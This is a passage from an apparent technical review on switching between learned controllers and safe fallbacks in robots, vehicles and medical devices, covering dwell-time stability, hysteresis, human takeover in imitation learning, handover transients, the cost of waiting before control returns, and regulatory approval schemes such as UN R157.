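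The routine tells temporary faults from lasting ones by trying to recover, without forecasting. Wang, Loo and Hsu ran 20 trials per type of failure on a four-legged robot. With one policy, the robot called for help after 5 seconds in all 20 trials with a blacked-out camera. It recovered from 17 of 20 sudden close obstacles, in about 2 seconds on average, and from 15 of 20 spots where it had got stuck. In some of the other five, a misleading heat map steered it back into the same spot. With recovery movements chosen at random, it recovered from only 11 of each, so knowing the cause of the alarm helped. With a second policy, recovery from obstacles took almost 9 seconds, probably because the alarm values fell slowly after the obstacle was gone.

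Trying to recover is risky when the fault is lasting, because the robot may keep moving for several seconds without a working camera. A robot that uses a time limit can also treat a long but temporary fault as a lasting one, for instance if a crowd blocks its way for a minute.

Two other recent papers test safety under changing conditions without switching between two controllers. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts changes in a simulated highway merge and uses the forecasts to restrict the policy's actions. With frequent changes, this reduced the collision rate from 18.8% to 0.2% for one learning algorithm and from 16.2% to 0.2% for another. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightens its safety limits when the environment is predicted to change faster than the policy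 can adapt. Violations soon after a change fell from 6.9% to 4.4%, although a simpler variant that only applied a shield had fewer violations later. A switch could use the same comparison to postpone a return while conditions are changing too fast for the policy.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies switching between a learned controller and a fallback when the dynamics of the controlled system are unknown and change between several modes. It proves a limit on the total number of steps for which the fallback must be in control. The proof covers only linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus random noise, so it does not apply to a car in traffic.

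## Prevent rapid switching and instability

Repeated takeovers and returns can make the plant unstable even if each return is safe. Two controllers can each be stable, meaning that they bring the plant back to its target after a disturbance, but still drive it further and further from the target when they alternate. Dynamic Simplex discourages frequent switching with a penalty, but this does not guarantee that the plant will settle.

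### How two stable controllers become unstable together

Kloos and Majumdar published a small example in 2013. The plant's state is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the target is (0, 0). The state changes according to

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₁ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the controller's commands. The two controllers are:

- Fallback: u₁ = −0.01x₁ and u₂ = −0.01x₂
- Performance controller: u₁ = −0.01x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = 0.5x₁ − 0.01x₂

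The plant follows a shrinking circle around the target under the fallback, and a shrinking ellipse, twice as wide as it is high, under the performance controller. A full turn takes 6.3 time units with either controller and brings the plant 6% closer to the target.

Suppose the plant starts at (0, 1) and the performance controller drives for a quarter turn. The plant follows the ellipse out to (1.97, 0). If the fallback drives the next quarter turn, the plant follows a near-circle to (0, −1.94), where it is almost as far from the target. The performance controller then starts again, on an ellipse almost twice as large. After one full turn of alternating this way, the plant is 3.8 times as far from the target as at the start.

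To rule this out, Kloos and Majumdar use a Lyapunov function for each controller, an energy function that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls while that controller acts. The functions are V₀ = x₁² + x₂² for the fallback and V₁ = x₁² + 4x₂² for the performance controller. Each falls at the rate λ = 0.02, or 2% of its current value per time unit.

When control switches, the new controller's energy function applies, and its value may be higher. The number μ is the largest factor by which one function can exceed the other. With the functions as printed, V₁ can be four times V₀, so μ is 4. Half of an energy function is still an energy function, so V₁ can be replaced with x₁²/2 + 2x₂². Neither function is then ever more than twice the other, so μ is 2.

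The plant settles if the *average dwell time* τₐ, roughly the average time between switches, satisfies

τₐ > ln μ / λ = 50 ln 2 ≈ 34.7.

The energy halves in 34.7 time units, which cancels the doubling that a switch may cause. Without halving V₁, the same formula would give 69.3 time units. A system has average dwell time τₐ if the number of switches in any period of length T is at most N₀ + T/τₐ. The constant N₀ permits a few switches in quick succession, which matters because a takeover cannot be delayed.

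### Fixed and adaptive waiting times

The switch in this example acts eight times per turn, so the average dwell time must exceed 44.1 steps, and Kloos and Majumdar use 45. Their safety rule forces a takeover whenever the plant would cross the positive x₁ axis in the next step, so the performance controller can never run for more than seven steps at a time.

Only the return to the performance controller can be delayed, so both rules set how long the fallback stays in control. The fixed rule keeps the fallback in control for 89 steps after every takeover. Even if the performance controller then runs for only one step, the two switches take 90 steps, an average of 45 steps per switch. This rule needs only a counter, but it doesn't account for how long the performance controller was in control.

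The adaptive rule also counts those steps. If the performance controller regularly runs for 30 steps, the fallback needs to run for only 60. With N₀ = 2, the waiting time never drops below 44 steps, because the next takeover might come one step after the return. The switch has to store a little more information, but the calculation takes constant time.

The table below compares these rules with two others. Kloos and Majumdar measured the 75.4% and 6.3% figures, and the other figures follow from their equations.

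| When control returns | Share of time on the performance controller | Does the plant settle? |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is safe | 75.4% | No |
| After 89 steps | At most 7.3% | Yes |
| After the adaptive waiting time | 6.3%, with a ceiling of 7.8% | Yes |
| After half a turn (4 steps) | 50% | Yes, if the model is accurate |

The 7.8% ceiling is seven steps out of every 90. Kloos and Majumdar give it as 0.07, but they also say the adaptive rule achieved about 80% of the limit, which fits 0.078.

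That ceiling applies only to rules that keep the average dwell time at 45 steps, which assumes that switches happen at the worst points of the turn. A rule that uses the plant's position can do much better. Four steps of the fallback take the plant half a turn, to a point opposite the takeover and slightly closer to the target. V₁ has the same value at opposite points equally far from the target, so it is now slightly lower than at the takeover, and it keeps falling while the performance controller drives the other half turn. Returning control after four steps would therefore let the plant settle with the performance controller running half of the time. The designer would need to know how fast the plant turns and have an energy function for the performance controller.

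### Why the bicycle lost almost nothing

Kloos and Majumdar also simulated a bicycle with two steering controllers and periodic disturbances. The adaptive rule used the better controller 71% to 82% of the time overall, and more than 99% of the time when it was safe to do so.

They explain this by comparing time scales. Their dwell time for the bicycle was 27 milliseconds, and the disturbances came every 0.2 to 1 second, so the dwell time had usually run out before the better controller was safe again. In the first example, the dwell time of about 35 time units is more than five times as long as the turn that forces each takeover, so it almost entirely determines when control returns.

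The 27-millisecond dwell time seems to be miscalculated. The printed values of μ and λ give 54 milliseconds, and the printed λ of 17.9 is itself too high, because the better controller's slowest motion limits λ to about 2.1. But these two controllers don't need a dwell time, because the function x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 12x₂² decreases under both. If it is used as the energy function for both controllers, the energy doesn't jump at a switch, so μ is 1 and ln μ is 0. An engineer with two such controllers should look for a shared function before imposing a dwell time.

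### Waiting times for learned controllers

The dwell-time formula assumes that both controllers are stable and have known energy functions. A learned policy usually has no known energy function, so the designer cannot calculate μ or λ. The designer can still base the waiting time on the fallback alone, as the SeC-Learning Machine does with its fixed number of steps. This gives the plant time to recover after each takeover, whatever the policy does next.

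Waiting before returning control can take up most of the driving time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues combined a learned controller with a simple path follower as the fallback, on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. The longest recovery from a state in the fallback's safe region took 12.45 seconds, and they used that as the waiting time after every takeover.

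On a simulated track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. The combined system strayed at most 0.708 m, but its average speed of 0.492 m/s was nearly the same as the fallback's 0.490 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the fallback covers 6.2 m in 12.45 seconds, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 m long, so the learned controller probably had little time to drive before the next corner.

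In their 2026 system, Jäger and colleagues dropped the fixed waiting time. Control returns when the robot enters a small region around the path in which the fallback provably converges. In an idealised simulation, where the robot moved exactly as the model predicts, recoveries took between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds on average and never more than 4.45 seconds. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, one of the robot's two fallbacks drove for 5.9 seconds on average. These times are not directly comparable with the earlier 12.45 seconds because the 2025 system used a different fallback. The new rule also shortens takeovers caused by false alarms. In one test on the real robot, a jump in the planned path caused a takeover that lasted a single control period. Under the 2025 rule, the fallback would have kept control for 12.45 seconds.

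Jäger and colleagues argue that any switching is stable once the robot is inside this region, because one energy function covers the region. But they certified that function only for the fallback controller, and the learned controller may increase it. Safety therefore still depends on the takeover test, and there is no proof that the robot will settle while control alternates.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis returns control only after the system has recovered by a certain amount, however long that takes. The rover, for instance, has to reach about twice the clearance that triggered the takeover. Small fluctuations around one threshold no longer cause switching, and a plant that recovers quickly gets its performance controller back quickly.

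The gap between the thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches only if the plant's speed is limited. A gust of wind can carry a light drone across the gap almost instantly, and sensor noise larger than the gap causes switching even when the drone hovers. A wider gap helps with both problems but keeps the fallback controller active for longer. Designers can combine hysteresis with a short waiting time so that neither the gap nor the wait has to be large.

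Hysteresis may also make no difference. Jäger and colleagues tried returning control at the edge of their region and at 90% and 80% of the energy value at the edge. The setting had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed from its path. They did not publish the number of switches for each setting, so their test doesn't show whether hysteresis reduced switching.

### When the fallback is a person

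Frequent switching is especially costly if the fallback is a human supervisor, who has to stop other work, take control of the robot and understand the situation. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on this person as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches, D the number of actions the person performs and L the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20.

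LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, a method in which the robot learns by imitating a supervisor. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold β_H. The supervisor takes over when the classifier predicts a difference above β_H, and the robot resumes control when it no longer does. If the classifier wrongly predicts a smaller difference during an intervention, the intervention ends too early.

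LazyDAgger keeps the takeover rule but changes how control returns to the robot. While the supervisor is acting, both the supervisor's action and the one the robot would have chosen are available, so the system measures the difference between them instead of predicting it. Control returns only when this difference falls below β_R, which is lower than the takeover threshold β_H. During training, the method also adds noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot encounters more varied states.

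On three simulated robots, with a trained program standing in for the human, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Its longer interventions can require more actions, however, so it reduced the total burden on the three robots only if a switch took longer than 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions respectively.

Hoque and colleagues then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric with a human's help. These are the totals for ten trials per method, without further learning or added noise:

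| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed nine more human actions but 32 fewer switches, so it reduced the burden if a switch took longer than 0.28 actions. Five of SafeDAgger's failures occurred when trials reached the 15-action limit because its interventions ended before they had helped enough. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not switch to human control, which a better return rule cannot fix. The trials do not separate the effect of the stricter threshold from the effect of measuring the difference. LazyDAgger also assumes that the task can pause during a switch, which suits folding fabric but not driving a car.

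Later methods have mostly changed when the human takes over. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), ThriftyDAgger requests help in unfamiliar states and in states where the robot seems unlikely to complete its task. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot decides when to switch to the human without access to the human's action. Deciding when to switch back is easier, because the human's action is available for comparison during an intervention.

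*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general model to estimate from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. If progress drops sharply or stops, a person takes over and finishes the task, so control never returns to the policy within the same attempt. This rules out rapid switching, but after a false alarm the person has to do the rest of the task. In the paper's tests on real robots, ThriftyDAgger and another earlier method often raised alarms during attempts that were going well, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

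### The jolt at handover

Even a single switch can disturb the plant, because the two controllers may output very different commands at that moment. If the rover's fallback is braking with full force and the policy calls for full acceleration, the command jumps from −1.6 to +1.6 m/s² in one step. On a real vehicle, this could make the wheels slip or damage the load.

A controller's memory can make the jump worse. Many industrial controllers add up past errors and increase their output until the error disappears. When such a controller is inactive, its output has no effect on the plant, so the error remains and the sum keeps growing, which engineers call *windup*.

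Control Global's *Ensuring the right controller is in charge* illustrates windup with a furnace that heats a fluid to 430 °F. One controller regulates the fluid's temperature, and a safety controller is meant to keep the furnace tubes below 600 °F. The fuel valve follows the lower of their two outputs. While the tubes are cool enough, the safety controller's output climbs to 100%. When they overheat, that output must fall to the other controller's 65% before the safety controller can take control of the valve, and by then the tubes have reached 618 °F.

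Windup also affects the return to normal control. While the safety controller restricts the fuel, the fluid is too cold, so the temperature controller's output winds up to 100%. Once the original problem is gone, the fluid temperature overshoots to 452 °F before that output has fallen far enough for the temperature controller to regain control.

The remedy is to make the inactive controller track the command that actually reaches the valve. Its output is the sum of a term proportional to the present error and a stored value B, which it updates by

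B ← (Δt/τᵢ) · u + (1 − Δt/τᵢ) · B.

Here u is the command the valve received, Δt is the time step, and τᵢ sets how quickly B follows u. If the valve is at 62%, B also settles at 62%. When the tubes pass 600 °F, the error term turns negative, the safety controller's output falls below 62%, and the safety controller takes over immediately.

The rover's policy computes each action from the current state alone, so it has no memory that could wind up. But a policy that uses its own previous actions as input could drift in a similar way during a takeover if it received the actions it proposed instead of those the plant carried out.

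Tracking does not help if the next controller can't handle the plant's current speed. The learned controller in the 2025 delivery robot could drive at 1 m/s, while its fallback was limited to 0.5 m/s. The simulations that defined the fallback's safe region applied each new speed instantly, so they left out the time a real robot needs to slow down.

The 2026 robot had two fallbacks, one with a larger safe region and one designed for higher speed. During a recovery, it could change from the first to the second but not back, so the two couldn't alternate rapidly. When the switch's lookahead was ten control periods, each fallback alone kept the real robot within 1 m of its path. With both in use, the robot exceeded this limit in 3 of 43 takeovers, by up to 11 cm, after switching directly to the faster fallback. Increasing the lookahead to 15 periods prevented this.

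### Smoother transitions

*Command Governor Supervisor Scheme Based On Region Of Attraction* (Sousa, 2020) allows a switch only when the plant's state lies in the next controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which that controller brings the plant to its target. If the state includes speed, this rules out a handover at a speed the next controller cannot manage. The system also resets the controllers' accumulated errors at each switch to keep the command continuous. In Sousa's simulations, the plant changed modes faster than with a dwell time, because it did not have to wait once it was in the next controller's region.

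This rule makes a single switch safe but does not prevent the instability in Kloos and Majumdar's example. Each of their controllers brings the plant to its target from anywhere, so both regions of attraction cover the whole plane and the rule would permit every switch. The rule also requires knowing the learned policy's region of attraction, which is usually unknown.

Blending avoids a sudden change by mixing the performance controller's command, u_p, with the fallback's command, u_f: u = (1 − σ)u_p + σu_f. The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches danger. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out and that a blended system is hard to prove safe. If the rover's policy accelerates at full force while the fallback brakes at full force, equal weights produce no acceleration, and the rover keeps driving toward the obstacle.

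Ramping changes the weights over time instead. After a return, the policy's share of the command could rise by a tenth at each step, so the full change would take ten steps. A takeover should not use a ramp, because the safety proof assumes that the fallback has full control at once. During a ramp, the switch also has to test the mixed command, since that is what the plant carries out. Mixing two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, for example when one steers left of an obstacle and the other steers right.

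### Safety filters and their own chattering

A safety filter corrects single actions, so it involves no handover, but it can still cause rapid switching. Jäger and colleagues explain that near the boundary of the safe states, small fluctuations can repeatedly turn the safety constraint on and off. This *chattering* makes the commands jerky, which reduces performance and wears out motors and valves.

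A waiting time is harder to add to a filter than to a Simplex switch. A fallback controller can safely stay in control for a few steps longer than necessary, but a filter computes each correction for one state and one proposed action, so repeating it in the next step may be useless or unsafe. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. For some plants, the solver may not finish in time, or no action may satisfy all the constraints, in which case the filter also needs a fallback.

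## Weigh an early return against a late one, and settle who approves it

Waiting times and stricter thresholds stop the two controllers from alternating rapidly, but they also keep the fallback in control for longer. How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm an early or late return would do. If control returns too early, the policy may soon fail again, while a late return sacrifices the policy's performance and leaves the plant exposed to the fallback's weaknesses.

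### Signs of an early return

A second takeover soon after a return is the clearest sign of an early return, but an engineer needs to know how often one would happen by chance. In the rover study by Phan and colleagues, 456 of 10,000 runs contained a takeover and a run lasted roughly 140 steps, which works out to about one such run per 3,000 steps of driving. If takeovers were no more likely after a return than at other times, about 1.6% of returns would be followed by another takeover within 50 steps, or five seconds. If the log shows 10%, either control is returning too early or the policy still has its old fault.

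The engineer can tell these causes apart by letting the fallback drive longer before control returns to the policy. If returns were too early, second takeovers should become rarer. If the policy is the problem, they will continue at the same kind of obstacle however long the wait, and the policy needs more retraining.

Margins give an earlier warning because they shrink before any test fails. The rover's margin is its clearance minus the clearance it needs at its present speed. Suppose the smallest margin in the ten steps after a return was 0.30 m last month and is 0.08 m now. No takeover has happened yet, but at top speed the rover would use up that margin in one control step. An average over all steps could hide this decline, so the log should include the smallest margin after each return.

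Some early returns do not appear in the takeover record because the monitor that should have blocked them had failed. The log should therefore contain, for each return, the result of every test that could have prevented it. If most returns depended on a single monitor, the engineer can repeat those decisions with data from another sensor and look for different results.

### Signs of a late return

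A late return rarely raises an alarm, because the plant can stay safe throughout. The usual signs are missed targets, timeouts and a growing share of time on the fallback. That growth doesn't prove returns are late, because the plant may have been in danger for all of that time.

Shadow mode gives the engineer a better measure, which is the number of steps in which the fallback was in control even though the policy's proposed action would have passed the takeover test. A single acceptable proposal means little, so the count should include only unbroken runs of, say, ten or more such steps. Even a run that long shows only that each proposal was safe from the state the fallback had reached. If the policy had been in control, it might have taken the plant to different states.

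A late return can also deprive the policy of experience. Under Phan and colleagues' method, a long takeover brings more updates, but none of the new samples follows the policy for more than one step. Real-DRL's student learns partly from its own driving, and it drives less if control returns late. An engineer can log the share of new samples that comes from the policy's own driving. If that share falls and the policy stops improving, late returns are a possible cause.

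### The artificial pancreas and the missing upper limit

A takeover that lasts too long delays a rover, but it can injure a patient with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L, with a target of 7.8. They call a state recoverable if glucose will not fall below 4 mmol/L with the insulin pump switched off, so their definition ignores the upper limit.

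A patient at 20 mmol/L therefore counts as safe, even after many hours without insulin. But a lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The safety proof remains correct because it doesn't cover this harm.

The policy earns 10 points per step at the target glucose level, but loses 11 points at 12 mmol/L and 38 at 15. This discourages the policy from letting glucose rise, but doesn't affect the fallback, which always gives zero insulin.

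Adding the upper limit to the safety definition would not be enough. With the pump off, glucose in a patient who makes no insulin will eventually pass 11 mmol/L, so no state would satisfy both limits indefinitely under this fallback. The recoverable region would be empty, and the switch would have to reject every action.

The designer needs a different fallback or a time limit on this one. A small fixed dose would slow the rise in glucose, but it could push glucose below 4 mmol/L in a patient who is already low. With a time limit, the guarantee covers a finite period. For example, the switch might verify that glucose will stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L for the next hour with the pump off, and alert the patient before the hour ends.

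The return condition reduces the problem in most cases. The switch simulates the policy's next doses, and a given dose is less likely to cause a dangerous low when glucose is higher, so the condition should become easier to meet as glucose rises. But a policy that proposes very large doses could keep failing the test, so the worst policies could leave the patient without insulin the longest. Retraining removed all takeovers in Phan and colleagues' tests, but the fallback is there in case the policy still fails. The log should record the highest glucose level during each takeover and the time since the last dose.

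### What a second of waiting is worth

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose control returns t seconds after the takeover, and the chance that the return causes harm is 0.1·e^(−0.5t). The chance starts at 10% and falls by about 39% every second. Harm costs 1,000 units, and each second of waiting costs 1 unit. The expected cost is

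C(t) = 1,000 · 0.1·e^(−0.5t) + t = 100·e^(−0.5t) + t.

Waiting longer is worthwhile while the expected harm falls faster than the loss from waiting rises, that is, while 50·e^(−0.5t) is greater than 1. The two rates are equal at t = 2 ln 50 ≈ 7.8 seconds, when the total expected loss is 9.8 units, compared with 100 for returning at once.

Returning four seconds before the best moment adds 8.8 units to the expected loss, compared with 2.3 for returning four seconds after it. If waiting is harmless and loses little, it is better to wait slightly too long than to return too early.

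More generally, let p₀ be the initial chance of harm, k the rate at which it falls, H the cost of harm and c the cost of waiting per second. The best wait is

t* = ln(k·p₀·H/c) / k

if k·p₀·H is greater than c, and zero otherwise. The following table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 s |
| Harm costs 10,000 units | 12.4 s |
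| Waiting costs 10 units per second | 3.2 s |
| Waiting costs 50 units per second or more | 0 s |
| Waiting is free at first, and its cost per second rises by 1 unit every second | 4.7 s |
| The chance of harm falls at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 23.0 s |
| The rate is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability | 16.2 s |

The row where harm grows over time resembles an artificial pancreas, where a short interruption does little damage but a long one is dangerous. A fixed waiting time that suits a rover could be far too long for such a system.

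The decay rate is harder to know than the costs. If an engineer assumes a rate of 0.5 and the true rate is 0.1, control returns after 7.8 seconds with a 4.6% chance of harm. The expected cost is then 53.6 units, compared with 33.0 for a wait of 23 seconds. If the engineer assumes 0.1 and the true rate is 0.5, the expected cost is 23.0 units instead of 9.8. An engineer who considers both rates equally likely should wait 16.2 seconds, longer than the 11.3 seconds calculated from the average rate of 0.3.

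However, a slower decay doesn't always call for a longer wait. In this example, the best wait reaches its maximum of about 37 seconds at a decay rate of 0.027. At rates of 0.01 or less, the best wait is zero because the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the benefits.

A broken camera is the extreme case, with a rate of zero. The formula then gives an immediate return, but only because it requires control to return at some point. Returning adds a loss of 100 units whenever it happens, while each second on the fallback adds 1 unit. A vehicle with less than 100 seconds left to drive should therefore finish on the fallback, and one with a longer journey should stop for repair if it can do so safely and with little loss.

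The harm from an early return depends on whether the takeover test is sound. If it is, an early return can't cause a collision, but it can cause another takeover. A takeover on the rover lasts 15.6 seconds on average, so the harm would be about 16 units instead of 1,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is zero. Long waits make sense mainly when designers doubt the takeover test or when switching itself could make the plant unstable.

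To estimate the decay rate, engineers need returns after different waits. A system that always waits ten seconds gives them only one point on the curve. Varying the wait at random between 8 and 20 seconds would give them more, and has little downside if the fallback is harmless. Harm should be too rare to fit a curve to, so it is more practical to measure second takeovers, although these may not become rarer at the same rate as harm.

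### Fallbacks with a deadline

A fallback that recovers faster makes this choice easier. *SOTER* and Real-DRL already require recovery in finite time, but that time may be long. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) lets the designer set a deadline. It distinguishes a safe region from a smaller preferred region, where the performance controller normally works. The fallback must bring the plant into the preferred region before the deadline without leaving the safe region.

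Their method turns the deadline into a requirement on an energy function V. At every control step, V must fall by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (r_P/r_S)^(2/n),

where n is the number of steps before the deadline. The distance r_P runs from the target to the nearest point on the edge of the preferred region, and r_S runs from the target to the farthest point on the edge of the safe region. Suppose r_P is a quarter of r_S and the controller acts every 20 ms. For a deadline of 2.5 seconds, V must fall by 2.2% per step. For a deadline of one second, it must fall by 5.4%.

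A solver then looks for a fallback that achieves this decay from as many states as possible. Meeting a short deadline conflicts with recovering from many states, as results for a simulated pendulum on a cart show. With a deadline of 2.5 seconds, Adhikary and Dey found suitable fallbacks at eight control periods, from 20 to 240 ms. With a two-second deadline, they found fallbacks at three periods, and with a one-second deadline, the regions from which the fallbacks could recover were too small to use. For a simulated aircraft, they found fallbacks at five control periods even with the one-second deadline.

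A tighter deadline can shorten each takeover, but it can also shrink the recoverable region. The switch then has to intervene earlier, and possibly more often, so the total time on the fallback may not fall.

The system has fallbacks with different control periods. To save computing time, it changes to one that acts less often when the processor is busy and the plant is moving towards safety. The performance controller regains control once the plant is in the preferred region and the current fallback has run for at least two steps. Takeover and return share one boundary, so only this two-step minimum protects against rapid switching between the controllers.

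The proof of the deadline also has a gap. Adhikary and Dey treat a fall in V as a matching fall in distance, which is correct only if V weights all directions equally. If V = x₁² + 4x₂² and the plant starts at (0, 1), V starts at 4. To bring the plant to a quarter of its original distance, the method requires V to fall to a sixteenth of its starting value, or 0.25. But V is 0.25 at (0.5, 0), which is still half the original distance from the target. The designer could avoid this error by using V instead of distance to measure both regions.

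In Adhikary and Dey's simulations, the plant returned to the preferred region on time from every starting state they plotted. They used linearised models, which are accurate only near the target, and left nonlinear plants and real-world tests to future work.

### Automatic return or a person's approval

In the waiting model, a person's approval is worth the delay only if it prevents more expected loss than the delay adds. After 7.8 seconds, the chance of harm is 0.2% and the expected loss from harm is 2 units. Even a person who recognised every harmful return could prevent no more than that, so an approval that took longer than two seconds would not be worthwhile. If the fault is lasting, the chance of harm stays at 10% and the expected loss at 100 units. A person who takes a minute to inspect the plant and finds every such fault then reduces the expected loss by 40 units, after subtracting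 60 for the delay.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes a similar distinction for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers itself and controls its own speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. If a collision is imminent, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre, which means braking harder than 5 m/s² or swerving. It must continue the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. Afterwards, the system continues to operate, and if the car has stopped, it may drive off again without anyone's approval.

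If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request for at least ten seconds, or a severe failure occurs, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stop in the safest place it can reach. The automated lane keeping system then switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

Restarting the engine prevents an immediate return and makes the driver take a deliberate step, but it doesn't repair anything. The checks come when the driver activates the system again. The driver must be belted and available, the road and weather must be suitable, the device that records exchanges of control between the system and the driver must be working, and the system must have no relevant failure and pass a self-check. The regulation's example of a self-check is confirming that the sensors have detected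 at least one object as far away as their declared range since the car started. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists a later amendment to the terms for the system's status after an engine start, so the current wording may differ.

The regulation also counts a driver as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. A switch could likewise require two tests with different inputs to agree before it returns control to a learned policy.

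Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft such as the F-16 returns control without approval, although the performance controller here is a human pilot. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, then gives control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot may still be unconscious after a hard turn, but the system can return control anyway because it keeps checking the flight path and can pull up again. The safety proof for Simplex uses the same argument.

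### Approving the safeguard instead of the policy

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. Its title once referred only to unmanned aircraft (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), but the standard now covers aircraft systems in general. Under the standard, a safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function misbehaves or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor "disengages the complex function and initiates a recovery function" (ASTM, 2021).

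With this approach, the safety case depends on the monitor and the recovery function. In principle, engineers could then retrain the policy without proving each new version safe, as long as the safeguard still covers everything that version might do. They would still need a release test to check whether it performs well. A designer who wants to return control must also show that the monitor can intervene again immediately after the complex function re-engages.

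Such an approval is valid only while its assumptions hold. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) makes this point about telecommunication networks, where one automated controller can change the conditions under which engineers or another controller judged an action acceptable. The paper proposes recording the assumptions behind each decision and reassessing the decision when one of them changes. For the rover, the record would include its maximum deceleration, the range of its sensors and the assumption that obstacles stand still. If the rover moves from dry ground to wet grass, the approval should lapse, even if nobody has changed the software.

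### Approval in stages

An approver can also start by granting limited permission. The original version of UN Regulation 157 restricted automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The UN added this condition because stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous at higher speeds.

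An engineer could introduce a retrained rover policy similarly. The new version would first run in shadow mode, then drive at half speed, where the rover needs only 0.26 m of clearance, and finally at full speed. It would have to pass a test before moving to each new stage. For example, 300 independent runs without an unrecoverable action would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for the stage tested, because a policy that is safe at half speed may still fail at full speed.

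Each stage also needs a rule for going back. The engineer might require that, after two takeovers within 50 steps of a return, the fallback keep control until someone has examined the log. Return is then automatic after isolated mistakes but needs manual approval after repeated ones. Reviewers also get fewer requests, which matters because someone who approves dozens of harmless returns a day may stop examining them.

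The fallback must stay safe for as long as the examination takes. A stationary rover can wait overnight, but a patient whose artificial pancreas has its pump off cannot, so the designer must arrange another source of insulin before requiring approval.

The following table is one way to divide the decisions:

| Decision | Who approves it | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a passing danger | The switch | At the next takeover |
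| Return after a fault that may be lasting, or after repeated takeovers | A person who can inspect the plant and the log | When the fault or the pattern recurs |
| Use of a retrained policy | An engineer, on the basis of a release test | When anyone updates the policy again |
| Change to the fallback, the takeover test or the plant model | The people responsible for the safety proof | When one of the proof's assumptions no longer holds |

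The engineer who retrains the policy should not be the only person to approve a looser takeover test, because a looser test can make the policy look better without improving it.
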